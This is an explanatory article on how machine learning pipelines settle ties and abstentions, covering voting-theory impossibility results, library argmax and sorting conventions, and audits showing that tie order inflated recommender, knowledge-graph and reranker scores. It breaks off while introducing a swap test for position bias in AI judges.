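# Hidden Tie-Breaking When Machine Learning Pipelines Decline to Decide

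## Ties, abstentions and why something must settle them

A machine learning pipeline is a chain of software steps, at least one of them a trained model, that turns an input into an outcome. Pipelines rank job applicants, send customer messages to the right department, choose the first film in a streaming menu and pick the better of two draft answers. The model's scores usually settle the outcome, but sometimes two options have the same score, a panel of models splits its votes evenly, or the model returns "I don't know". One applicant still gets the interview and one film appears first in the menu, so some other part of the pipeline makes the selection. An engineer may have written that part on purpose, or the selection may be a side effect of how a sorting routine works, in which case the people who run the pipeline may never learn that it happened.

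### One interview slot, three applicants

Suppose a company has one interview slot, and a model scores three applicants: Amara 0.9, Bilal 0.9 and Chen 0.4. Amara and Bilal are in a *tie*, meaning that a step scores or ranks two or more options exactly equally. Together they form a *tie block*, the group of options that share one score in a ranking. If Bilal had scored 0.899, the two would be in a *near-tie*, where the gap is too small for the step to detect reliably and slightly different training data could reverse the order.

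Near-ties are harder to group than exact ties. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, so exact ties sort options into separate blocks. But A can be too close to B to call, and B too close to C, even when A and C are far enough apart to rank. The Hugging Face Decision Index, a leaderboard for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, lets models share a rank when their scores lie within a margin of 0.9 points. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models shared third place in the edition of 22 October 2026. With a margin like that, scores of 70.0, 69.4 and 68.8 make two near-ties, but the highest and lowest differ by 1.2. Someone has to decide where the block ends, and that decision already favours some options over others.

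The company's model names the applicant with the highest score if there is exactly one, and otherwise returns "no decision". An output that does not choose among the options is called an *abstention*. Four pipelines use this model and differ only in the step after it.

| Step after "no decision" | Who gets the slot | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| First in list | Amara | Amara's application arrived first |
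| Random draw | Amara or Bilal, with equal chances | A random number |
| Preset default | Chen | A company rule that favours internal applicants |
| Human review | Bilal | A recruiter learned that Bilal can start sooner |

The model's output is identical in all four pipelines, so an audit of the model alone could not tell them apart. A *default option* takes effect unless someone actively chooses another, and it need not be one of the tied options. The company reserved the slot for its internal applicant, Chen, unless the model selected someone else. The model selected no one, so the rule correctly gave Chen the slot with a score of 0.4, ahead of two applicants who scored 0.9.

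A *deferral* is an abstention that passes the case to a named person or another model, as with the recruiter. A *fallback* is any step that runs when a model gives no usable answer. *Arbitration* means settling an unresolved choice by any means, including accident. A *tie-break rule* is whatever selects one option from a tie, even if nobody thought of it as a rule.

Researchers use these words differently. Allahyar and colleagues reserve "abstention" for an "I don't know" answer that the model learned to give in training, and "deferral" for a confidence threshold that the application applies afterwards. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, study systems in which the fallback is one of the options the model can choose. For example, a customer's request to change an address goes to a dedicated service if there is one. If there isn't, the model has to select an option such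 as "Other", which sends the request to general support. In all of these systems, the model gives no regular answer in some cases, and a later step handles them.

### The pipeline as two functions

Two functions are enough to describe this. The model *h* takes an input *x* and returns either one of the options or "no decision". The later step *g* takes the inputs on which *h* returned "no decision" and produces an outcome. The pipeline as a whole, *f*, is then:

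- *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*), if *h*(*x*) is an option;
- *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*), if *h*(*x*) is "no decision".

If every case ends in some outcome, *h* and *g* together always select an option. When *h* returns an option, that option becomes the outcome. When it doesn't, *g* must supply one, because otherwise the case would not end. So *f* never outputs "no decision", even when *h* does.

If the company leaves the slot empty, that is also an outcome, with consequences for all three applicants, and *g* produced it. The possible outcomes can therefore outnumber the options that the model saw. *g* still produces an outcome if it abstains in turn. A recruiter who cannot decide may pass the file to a manager, who may pass it to a committee, but the chain stops at a last step or a deadline, and whatever happens there is the value of *g*. It is harder to say whether this means abstention never removes a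 choice, because it can matter a great deal who ends up choosing and what they know.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, describes a pipeline for ranked decisions that acts on the model's prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise falls back to a "safe default", such as a ranking by popularity or a manual review. Doku notes that research on deferral usually assumes the system defers to a human expert, whereas the fallback in a ranking system is often other software.

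*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which language models vote in small elections. If the software cannot read a model's response as a valid ballot, it records the result that an honest ballot would have produced. This is a sensible way to give invalid ballots no strategic benefit, and the benchmark reports the rate of invalid ballots separately. But it still counts a model that cast no valid ballot as having voted honestly.

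The share of cases left to *g* depends on the model's *coverage*, the share of cases it decides. Allahyar and colleagues report that their model GLiDE is 81.5% accurate when an application accepts every answer. If the application accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, accuracy rises to 97.4% but coverage falls to 56%. The application sends the other 44% of cases elsewhere, and the 97.4% does not measure what happens to them there.

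A single character in a formula can settle ties. Xie and colleagues test whether models can follow a rule for handing a question to a slower and better model only if *q*<sub>slow</sub> − *λc* > *q*<sub>fast</sub>, where each *q* is a model's estimated quality, *c* is the extra cost of the slow model and *λ* is the weight on cost. With a slow quality of 0.75, a weighted cost of 0.25 and a fast quality of 0.5, the two sides are equal, so the strict inequality keeps the question with the fast model, as Xie and colleagues state explicitly ("ties select Fast").

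In Allahyar and colleagues' rule for yes/no questions, the inequality sign works in the other direction. The application answers "yes" when the probability of yes is at least *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>), where *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a wrong yes and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a wrong no. At exactly that probability, the two answers have the same expected cost, and "at least" settles the tie as a yes. Replacing "at least" with "more than" would change only the outcome of ties.

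### Why a blind rule cannot pick between equals

A deterministic *g* that reads only the scores cannot pick between Amara and Bilal on neutral grounds, however well it is designed. The proof takes a few lines.

A rule is blind to names and order if reordering the applicants does not change its answer and renaming them changes only the name in the answer. It is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Suppose a rule with both properties receives "Amara 0.9, Bilal 0.9, Chen 0.4" and picks Amara.

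1. Swap the names Amara and Bilal throughout the input. Because the rule is blind to names, its answer must change with them, so it now picks Bilal.
2. The swapped input reads "Bilal 0.9, Amara 0.9, Chen 0.4". These are the same facts in another order. Because the rule is blind to order and deterministic, it must pick Amara, as before.
3. The rule names only one applicant, so this is a contradiction. Starting from Bilal leads to the same one.

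The proof still allows one pick, Chen. Swapping Amara and Bilal leaves Chen in place, so "if the top is tied, take the next one down" is a consistent, deterministic rule that does not favour any name, although it is a bad rule.

Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version for complete rankings. The rule's input is a set of standings that may contain ties, plus any other information the rule may use, such as the record of games in a tournament. If even one possible input has a symmetry that maps one player to another, no deterministic rule that ignores names can turn every input into a strict ranking. The symmetry need not be a swap of two players. For example, three football teams, Red, Blue and Green, might be level on points at the top of a league. Red beat Blue, Blue beat Green and Green beat Red, all by the same margin, and their results against everyone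 else match. Swapping two of these teams changes the record, but replacing Red with Blue, Blue with Green and Green with Red leaves it unchanged. A rule that ignores names and ranks Red above Blue would therefore also have to rank Blue above Green and Green above Red, which would put Red above itself.

The same fact appears in the design of neural networks. Some networks are *equivariant*, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. The output of such a network must have at least the symmetry of its input, according to *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024). *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) links this to the physicist Pierre Curie's principle that an asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. The paper demonstrates this with a network that learns to deform a square into a rectangle.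 A square has no preferred direction for stretching, so the network needs an extra input that marks one.

Language models that read their options as text generally do not guarantee the same decision when the options are reordered. In GLiDE, each option has its own code and its own place in the prompt. Allahyar and colleagues say the architecture lacks this guarantee, so they shuffle the options during training to come close to it. Such a model can therefore break a tie through the order of its options, before any later step receives the case.

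The proof is limited because equal scores do not make two applicants indistinguishable. Amara and Bilal have the same score but different CVs, so a *g* that uses more than the score may separate them on a relevant difference. Chess tournaments compare players level on points by a series of further criteria, including the Buchholz score, which is the sum of the points of a player's opponents. They use a coin flip or alphabetical order only if the players are still tied after that. Feys shows that any strict ranking rule that keeps interchangeable players next to each other divides in this way into a part that the information determines and a part that somebody has to supply from outside. The proof also does not cover near-ties. A rule may prefer 0.9 to 0.899 without favouring any name, but the difference may be noise.

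Feys lists four ways out of the impossibility: leave the tie in the output, let identity count, randomise, or bring in outside data. The interview example contains all four. The model left the tie in its output, the company's default let identity count, the draw randomised, and the recruiter brought in a starting date that the model never had. List order also relies on outside data, the time of arrival, though few people would call that a reason to interview someone. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) considers a further variant for recommender systems, which sorts tied items by a key computed from a published seed, the user's ID and the item's ID. The ranking is repeatable and independent of the input order, but it depends on the IDs.

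### An evenly split vote

Many pipelines ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. This is a vote, and voting theorists worked out decades ago the possible ways to handle a tie.

The starting point is May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Hansen (2009), in slides of the same title, restates the argument. Each voter reports 1 for option x, −1 for option y or 0 for indifference, and the group's result is also 1, −1 or 0. May set four conditions:

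- The rule gives exactly one of these results for every set of votes.
- Voters are interchangeable.
- Options are interchangeable, so that reversing every vote reverses the result.
- If x is winning or level and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Part of the proof is that equal numbers of 1s and −1s must give the result 0. If the result were 1, reversing every vote would have to give −1. But the reversed votes contain just as many 1s and −1s as before, so the result would also have to be 1.

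May's theorem is not an impossibility result, because it allows 0, a tie, as an outcome. In the terms used above, majority rule is an *h* that abstains on even splits. In a *forced choice*, the model or person must name one option and may not answer "equal". Three requirements then conflict. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives their usual names: *anonymity* means treating all voters alike, *neutrality* means treating all options alike, and *resolvability* means always naming one winner.

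The smallest case has two voters, Vera for x and Walt for y. Suppose that a deterministic rule meets all three demands and picks x. If the names of the options are swapped, Vera is for y and Walt is for x, so the winner must become y by neutrality. But there is still one vote for each option, and only the voters have traded places, so the winner must remain x by anonymity. This is a contradiction, and the same one arises if the rule picks y. The argument applies to any equal split between two options, such as 5 to 5 or 500 to 500.

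With an odd number of voters who all take a side, majority rule meets all three demands, so adding a third model to a panel of two solves the problem. This stops working once voters may be indifferent. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes an election for one seat in which every voter approves of both a and b. The two candidates tie regardless of the number of voters, even though all the voters agree.

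In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin found the exact condition for larger sets of options. The three demands are incompatible if and only if the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, leaving out the divisor 1 and allowing repeats. With two options, the only possible sum is 2 itself, so the demands are incompatible whenever the number of voters is even. With three options, the only possible sum is 3 itself, so they are incompatible when there are 3, 6 or 9 voters but not when there are 2. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a newer proof of Moulin's result.

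Even where the condition does not rule it out, a rule that meets all three demands may have to choose an option that every voter ranks last. Suppose two voters rank three options as a, b, c and b, a, c. Exchanging a and b leaves this pair of ballots unchanged, so the rule must choose c. The same problem arises in Chen's interview. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) records a separate, stricter result by Moulin for rules that never choose an option when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Feys quotes the stricter condition that the number of voters must share no factor above 1 with any number up to the number of options. For two options, the two conditions are the same.

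Each common way of settling an even split gives something up. List order, which Xia calls agenda tie-breaking, picks the tied option that comes first in a fixed order. It treats voters alike and always produces a winner, but it gives up neutrality, the equal treatment of options. A preset default also gives up neutrality.

Voter priority gives up anonymity. The usual form follows one designated voter's ranking whenever the others leave a tie. Hansen's slides give a cruder form in which one person's vote counts twice. That settles the split between Vera and Walt, but in a panel of three it creates a new tie whenever the privileged voter votes against the other two.

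A fair random draw meets all three demands, provided that equal treatment means equal chances. But it isn't deterministic, and the proof relies on determinism throughout. With a random draw, the same ballots can elect x today and y tomorrow, and nothing in the ballots explains why one option won.

Xia proves that any anonymous and neutral rule that allows ties has a tie-break that meets all three demands on every set of ballots where this is possible. Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) note in *The River Method* that ties between majority margins are rare when there are enough voters, but a panel of two or four models is too small to benefit from this.

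In practice, some ties are settled by index order in a sorted list, or by an answer's position in the prompt given to an AI judge (a large language model that grades answers or says which is better). Other ties and abstentions are settled by how "equal" verdicts are handled, by sampling, rounding or a lottery, or by a default option. Cases that a model declines may also go to a person or another model to decide.

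## Equal scores settled by index order

Suppose the company's software always names the applicant with the highest score and never returns "no decision". Amara and Bilal still have 0.9 each, but the software names only one of them, usually whoever comes first in the list. Programmers don't have to write a tie-break rule, because the standard functions for finding a maximum or sorting a list already include one.

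### How a program finds the highest score

The function *argmax* returns the position of the largest number in a list. A simple version works as follows:

1. Remember the first score and its position as the best so far.
2. Look at the next score. If it is strictly greater than the best so far, remember it and its position instead.
3. Repeat this to the end of the list, then return the remembered position.

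For the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the program starts with Amara. Bilal's 0.9 is not strictly greater than Amara's, so Amara stays. If step 2 used "at least as great" instead, Bilal would win.

The major libraries document this rule. According to the documentation for *argmax* in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, "the indices corresponding to the first occurrence are returned" if the maximum occurs more than once. The documentation for *torch.argmax* in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, has almost the same wording: "the indices of the first maximal value are returned". Data APIs' common standard for such libraries also specifies the first occurrence for *argmax*.

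Software has not always followed its documentation. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 reported that argmax picked the last of four equal values, and a respondent recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. An upgrade could therefore change which option wins a tie, even if the model and data stay the same. Some functions have no documented rule for ties. The thread *Whether `cummax.indices` returns first, last etc. occurence* concerns a PyTorch function that tracks the largest value so far as it moves through a list. The user's code relied on the function returning the last of several equal maxima, which was not documented, so the user added a test that would fail if the behaviour changed.

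Order can also matter inside a classifier. *KNeighborsClassifier*, in the machine learning library scikit-learn, labels a new case by a vote among the *k* most similar training examples. If neighbors *k* and *k* + 1 are equally distant but have different labels, the documentation warns that "the results will depend on the ordering of the training data". For example, if *k* is 1 and the training data has a "cat" at 1 and a "dog" at 2 on a number line, a new case at 1.5 is equally far from both, so the order of the training data determines its label.

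scikit-learn's *VotingClassifier* combines several models, and in its "hard" mode each model votes for one class. A test from the library's source code, which Farmonaut's *test voting* reproduces, checks that the classifier "selects smaller class label in tie". For text labels, "smaller" means earlier in the alphabet. If two models split between "approve" and "reject", the result is "approve". If the developer had named the same two classes "yes" and "no", the same split would give "no". The rule treats the models alike but not the options, so in the language of voting theory it gives up neutrality. The "soft" mode adds up the models' probabilities and takes the argmax, which makes exact ties less likely.

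### Sorted lists and document numbers

Many sorting routines are *stable*, meaning that items with equal scores keep their original order. If Amara and Bilal are tied and Amara comes first in the input, a stable sort from highest to lowest puts Amara above Bilal. But a program can also sort from lowest to highest and then reverse the list. This reverses the order of tied items too, so Bilal ends up above Amara, even though both programs sort correctly by score.

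Search engine researchers found a related problem in their evaluation software. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) runs shared tests of search systems and scores them with a program called trec_eval, which first re-sorts each system's results and orders tied documents by name. Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that a system's score therefore depends partly on luck. *Tie-breaking Bias in IR*, Cabanac's page at the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT, illustrates this with two fictional researchers. Alice and Bob both retrieve an irrelevant document with a score of 0.8, a relevant one with 0.8 and an irrelevant one with 0.5. Alice's relevant document is WSJ5, which trec_eval moves up to first place, so Alice's result is twice as good as Bob's. After Bob works on the system, it finds the relevant document WSJ4 instead of the relevant document AP8. Bob's result improves,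 but only because trec_eval ranks the new document higher based on its name. Cabanac and colleagues also compared this rule with fairer ones on 22 editions of TREC and found significant differences.

Search engines use similar rules. *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking* (Lin and Yang, 2019) explains that Lucene, a widely used open-source search engine, breaks ties by an internal document number. This number reflects the order in which documents entered the index. Several processes add documents at once to save time, so the order differs whenever someone rebuilds the index. The same query on the same documents can then return tied documents in a different order.

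Lin and Yang built five indexes for each of seven collections of news articles, tweets and web pages, and ran the same queries on all of them. They compared the results with those from a version that settles ties by permanent document IDs (for tweets, by putting the newest first). The differences were small, usually in the fourth decimal place. The largest was 0.0058, in the share of relevant documents among the first 30 results for a collection of tweets. Tweets tie more often because many have the same length. Even small differences make it hard to tell whether a change to the software introduced a bug. Settling ties by permanent ID made results repeatable, but it slowed simple queries by 18% to 26%, and one type of expanded query on tweets by 90%. Lin and Yang also had to alter tied scores slightly before passing results to trec_eval, which would otherwise have reordered the tied documents.

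### Where exact ties come from

Models often compute scores to many decimal places, so exact ties might seem rare. Some designs make them common.

Coarse features are one cause of tied scores. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* examines a score for Amazon beauty products that uses only three yes/no attributes: fragrance-free, cruelty-free and sulfate-free. These allow eight combinations, and products with the same combination get the same score for a given user profile. Each test list contains 31 products, so at least four must share a score, whatever the user's tastes.

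Rounding can also create ties between items that a model had distinguished. Many models pass their output *x* through a *sigmoid*, the function 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. But the common 32-bit number format, FP32, cannot store any value between about 0.99999994 and 1. The sigmoids of 18 and 25 both lie in that gap, closer to 1, so the computer stores both as exactly 1, and the sigmoid is said to be *saturated*.

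Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, traced many ties to an extra sigmoid in systems that recommend items to groups, such as friends choosing a film. These systems learn from pairs of items, one the group chose and one it did not, and training widens the gap between their scores. The standard method applies a sigmoid to the gap. Several recent systems also apply one to each score before computing the gap, then rank items by these compressed scores.

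Low-precision arithmetic has a similar effect. Developers often run models in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a *mantissa* that holds its digits. FP32 has 23 mantissa bits, while the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 have 10 and 7. From 0.5 up to 1, BF16 can therefore store only 128 values, spaced 1/256 apart.

*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search model that scores 100 passages for a query. In the low-precision format BF16, the five best passages all score exactly 1. So many passages share the next score, 0.99609375, that they extend past tenth place, and the scores alone do not determine which of them belong in the top ten. Across ten further datasets, the model's top 100 results contained about 81 different scores on average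 in BF16, compared with 99.85 in FP32.

### First, last or random: the knowledge graph case

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". To test whether a model can fill in missing facts, researchers hide the last part of a known triplet. The model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and the researchers record the rank of the correct one. A common measure is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). A correct answer ranked first counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on, and the MRR is the average over all test triplets.

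Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, became suspicious because some recent neural networks made large gains on one dataset but not on another. ConvKB, for example, scored 21.8% higher than the older model ConvE on FB15k-237 but 42.3% lower on WN18RR. On one question, ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers exactly the same score as the correct one. The average number of wrong answers tied with the correct one was 125 for ConvKB, 197 for another network, CapsE, and about 0.002 for ConvE.

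"A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods" traces the ties to ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. After this step, 87.3% of the values in ConvKB and 92.2% in CapsE were zero, compared with about 41% in ConvE. With so few nonzero values left, many different triplets gave the rest of the network the same input.

Sun and colleagues then tested the models with a stable sort under three protocols. TOP puts the correct answer first in the candidate list, BOTTOM puts it last, and RANDOM puts it at a random position. Under TOP, a model that gives every candidate the same score gets a perfect result. The following MRR values are for FB15k-237.

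| Model | Published | TOP | RANDOM | BOTTOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

The original evaluations of ConvKB and CapsE used the TOP protocol. Under RANDOM, both models fall well below ConvE, which they had appeared to beat. A fourth model, KBAT, dropped from a published 0.518 to 0.157 under all three protocols, not because of ties but because its original code had leaked test data into training.

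RANDOM is much closer to BOTTOM than to TOP for CapsE, partly because reciprocal rank falls quickly after first place. If 100 candidates tie for first, the correct answer scores 1 if it is placed first and 0.01 if it is placed last, but the average over all 100 places is only about 0.05. Most places in a large tie block score close to 0, so assuming that the correct answer comes first greatly inflates its score.

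Sun and colleagues recommend RANDOM because TOP favors models that give equal scores and BOTTOM penalizes them too heavily. They add that a real system can only choose randomly among equally good candidates, but the library rules above show that it can also take the first one.

### The expected score under random order

Evaluators can calculate a model's average score over random orders without drawing any. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* gives formulas for test lists with one relevant item. The simplest is for *Hit@k*, which is 1 if the relevant item is among the first *k* results and 0 otherwise.

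Let *a* be the number of items that score strictly higher than the relevant item, and let *t* be the size of its tie block, including the relevant item itself. The relevant item can then take any place from *a* + 1 to *a* + *t*. In a random order each of these places is equally likely, so the expected Hit@*k* is the share of them that lie in the top *k*. There are three cases:

- If at least *k* items score higher, none of the places are in the top *k*.
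- If the whole block fits into the top *k*, all *t* places are.
- If the block crosses the cutoff, *k* − *a* places are.

One formula covers all three:

Expected Hit@*k* = max(0, min(*t*, *k* − *a*)) / *t*

Suppose a model gives all 31 items in a list the same score and *k* is 10. No item scores higher, so *a* = 0 and *t* = 31, and the expected Hit@10 is 10/31, or about 0.32. But if the test file lists the relevant item first and the program uses a stable sort, that item stays first, and a model that has learned nothing gets a perfect Hit@10 of 1. If the file listed the relevant item last, the same model would get 0.

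The same reasoning works for *NDCG@k*, a measure that gives higher scores to higher places. With one relevant item, the score is 1 / log<sub>2</sub>(*r* + 1) if that item is at place *r* in the top *k*, and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The expected value is the average score over the *t* possible places. For 31 tied items and *k* = 10, this is 0.1466, compared with 1 if the relevant item always comes first.

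If *r* of the *t* tied items in a block are relevant, each place in the block holds a relevant item with probability *r*/*t*. Yang and colleagues use this to compute expected values for most common ranking measures, building on formulas Frank McSherry and Marc Najork published in 2008. Lin and Yang wrote in 2019 that wider use of those formulas would have prevented many of the problems they studied, but that few researchers had adopted them.

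### Audits of recommenders and search models

Ma and Cheng retrained five recent group recommendation systems using each system's official code. For each test case, the evaluation hides an item that the group chose and checks where the system ranks it. *HR@1*, the hit rate at 1, is the share of cases in which the hidden item is ranked first.

Ma and Cheng first kept a system's scores fixed and moved the hidden item to the first or last place in its tie block. On the CAMRa2011 dataset, the system DHMAE had an HR@1 of 0.9717 with the item first and 0 with it last. These are the best and worst possible tie orders, so neither number estimates the system's real quality. The expected value under random order is more informative, and the next table compares it with the result of the original evaluation code, averaged over three training runs.

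| System | HR@1, original code | HR@1, expected | Average number of items tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsRec | 0.2228 | 0.2209 | 1.00 |
| ITR | 0.6057 | 0.1420 | 5.31 |
| AlignGroup | 0.7400 | 0.1094 | 8.58 |
| DGGVAE | 0.9320 | 0.0611 | 18.17 |
| DHMAE | 0.9782 | 0.0002 | 5,524 |

The original code puts the hidden item at the start of the list and then sorts by score, which tends to rank it first among items with the same score. Replacing the original values with the expected ones completely reverses the order of the systems in this table. DHMAE's row is not directly comparable with the others because DHMAE ranks the hidden item against the full catalogue, while the other systems rank it against 100 sampled items. With about 5,500 items tied for first, a random draw would pick any given item about 0.02% of the time, which matches DHMAE's expected HR@1 of 0.0002.

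The drop in score depends on the cutoff. AlignGroup's HR@10 falls only from 0.8324 to 0.7776, because a block of eight or nine items often fits inside the top ten. Across datasets and tasks, systems with larger blocks at the top lost more of their score, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 when block size is measured on a log scale.

Ma and Cheng then removed the extra sigmoid and retrained the affected systems. ITR, AlignGroup and DGGVAE now had expected HR@1 values between 0.21 and 0.23 on CAMRa2011, about the same as ConsRec and an older baseline, CubeRec (0.2248), so the apparent progress had disappeared. DHMAE stayed at 0.0002, so ties were not its only problem.

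The extra sigmoid may still have helped training. On another dataset, Mafengwo, removing it lowered ConsRec's expected HR@1 from 0.6152 to 0.4901. Ma and Cheng suggest that it had made training smoother by shrinking the gaps between scores. Dividing each gap by 64 instead raised expected HR@1 to 0.6221 with almost no ties, so developers can keep the benefit without compressing the scores.

*Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* tests recommendations for individual users. Its Amazon audit uses 30,000 lists, each with one relevant product in first position followed by 30 sampled ones, and changes only the tie-break rule. When input order settles ties, the score based on three product attributes reaches an NDCG@10 of 0.85 and a Hit@10 of 0.9997. When a hash (a scrambled number computed from the user and item IDs) settles them instead, these fall to 0.17 and 0.3526. If all 31 products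 were tied, the expected values would be 0.1466 and 0.3226, so the attributes do only slightly better than chance.

The MovieLens part of the audit covers 10,000 users and scores films by six yes/no tags, such as "action" and "sci-fi". NDCG@10 drops from 0.84 under input order to 0.23 with the hash. Ranking the same films by popularity gives 0.5905 under both rules, because ties rarely affect the relevant film. The Amazon audit includes a similar check using a finer attribute score, which produces a tie in only 0.39% of lists. Its NDCG@10 is 0.1689 under input order and 0.1685 with the hash. The coarse score looks five times as good as the finer one under input order, but the two are almost equal with the hash.

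Tie order can also change which of two search models appears better. Yang and colleagues tested five models on 717 queries with 100 candidate passages each. In BF16 with ties in index order, Qwen3-Reranker scored 75.04 on NDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and gte scored 74.48. Under random tie order, Qwen3-Reranker's expected score was 68.38 and gte's was 74.22, so gte was clearly ahead. Qwen3-Reranker's scores under the best and worst tie orders differed by 25.59 points on average, far more than the gap between the two models.

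Index order raised the scores of all five models on this dataset and on a second one, AskUbuntu. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the candidate lists were built. In AskUbuntu, the evaluation code puts every relevant question before all the irrelevant ones, so index order always gives the highest score that the ties allow. On ten other datasets, index order helped some models and slightly hurt others, because its effect depends on which candidates come first in the file.

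### Hashes, random orders and exact averages

The audits use several remedies, which suit different purposes.

A *hash* function turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The repeatable sort key is a hash of a seed, the user's ID and the item's ID. Because the user's ID is included, the same product does not come first in its ties for every user. The key works both in a test and in a live shop, which has to show some product first. But the ranking is still only one of many possible orders, and another seed would give a different one.

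Hashes can also tie. The original Amazon evaluator converted its 64-bit hashes to 32-bit floating-point numbers, and in one of the 30,000 lists two different products had the same hash. The collision did not change the result, but it shows why *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* recommends a final fallback, such as the item ID.

Repeating the evaluation with many random orders gives an average and shows how much the result varies. With 100 different hash seeds, the coarse Amazon score had a mean NDCG@10 of 0.1694 and a standard deviation of 0.0012. The variation is small because each result is averaged over 30,000 lists. With 300 lists, the standard deviation would be about ten times as large, enough to hide a real difference between two good models.

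The exact expectation for the same score is 0.1693. It needs no random numbers and takes very little computing time, so it is the best choice for comparing models. But it is an average over rankings, not a ranking that a live system could show. It also does not describe what customers see if a shop settles ties by showing its oldest products first.

Some evaluators shuffle the candidates before sorting them. This works if they shuffle the whole list, although a single shuffle still leaves some noise. Moving only the relevant item to a random position can leave a bias. For example, if the relevant item ties only with the last of 30 irrelevant items, it is ahead of that item in 30 of its 31 possible positions, so it ranks higher 97% of the time instead of half the time. The RANDOM protocol of Sun and colleagues, as they describe it, also moves only the correct answer. The bias there should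 be small if the tied answers are spread evenly through the list.

Yang and colleagues instead reduce ties by running the model in BF16 but converting its raw outputs to FP32 just before the last step, such as the sigmoid. This often takes a single line of code. For Qwen3-Reranker, the average difference in score between the best and worst tie orders fell from 25.59 points to 1.13. Its score with ties in index order was 73.59, close to the 73.53 it reached with the whole model in FP32. Some ties remain because the raw BF16 outputs are already coarse.

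When a model produces large outputs, sorting by the raw outputs would preserve distinctions that are lost when sorting by their FP32 sigmoid values. For example, BF16 can store both 18 and 25, but the FP32 sigmoid of both is exactly 1. Yang and colleagues argue that sorting by the raw outputs would bring no further benefit because different 16-bit outputs always lead to different FP32 sigmoid values, but this is not true for outputs this large.

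A pipeline can also settle ties by something that matters. Lin and Yang report that the organisers of TREC's tweet search tests found that putting the newest of several tied tweets first improved results, which makes sense for people who search for recent posts. The Buchholz score in chess uses the same idea. Such a rule needs a reason that fits the task, and it may still leave some items tied.

A *permutation test* can check whether an evaluator depends on file order, whatever tie-breaking rule the developer chooses. The developer shuffles the candidates in each list, keeps their IDs, scores and relevance unchanged, and runs the evaluation again. If the evaluator is independent of input order, the ranking or expected score stays the same. The developer can also test the evaluator with a model that gives every item the same score. With one relevant item among 31, the expected Hit@10 should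 be 10/31, and a result near 1 means that the evaluator is placing the relevant item in the top 10 because of its position in the input.

### Rankers with few ties

Tie order makes little difference for rankers that seldom produce equal scores. Changing the tie-break rule barely altered the results for ConvE, ConsRec on CAMRa2011, the MovieLens popularity ranking and the finer Amazon score. The large drops came from models with many ties near the top.

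None of these studies estimates how common such models are. The Amazon and MovieLens audit covers two datasets and tests simple scores that might form part of a recommender, not complete commercial systems. Ma and Cheng chose five group recommendation systems whose code derives from ConsRec or is closely related to it, so the five are not independent cases, and one design decision may have spread from project to project.

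A model's numerical precision can change how often its scores tie. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-Reranker had no measurable tie problem in FP32 but had the largest one of any model in BF16. A team that tests a model in FP32 and later switches to BF16 to save money could therefore introduce ties that did not appear in its tests. Ranking the full catalogue instead of a sample does not prevent this, because a stable sort then settles ties by catalogue order.

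Counting ties is an easy way to check whether tie-breaking matters for a particular system. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* recommends reporting how many lists contain a tie, how many have a tie involving the relevant item, and how many have one crossing the cutoff. For the coarse Amazon score, a tie crossed the top-ten boundary in 99.94% of lists, so the tie-break rule helped determine the top ten almost every time.

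## Close comparisons settled by list position in AI judges

When a language model compares two answers, their order in the prompt can change the verdict even if one answer is better. A sorting routine, by contrast, uses list order only when two scores are exactly equal. The model's position bias matters most when the answers are close in quality. Developers use such comparisons to rank models, filter training data and choose between drafts, so answer order can affect all three.

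### The swap test

The pipeline fills a template with instructions, the question and two answers, usually labelled A and B, and the AI judge replies with a verdict. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), for example, prompts the judge for a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie.

One answer has to come first. To find out whether this matters, a developer can run the comparison twice with the answers in opposite slots. This is the swap test. If X is in slot A in the first prompt and Y is in slot A in the second, there are four possible results without ties:

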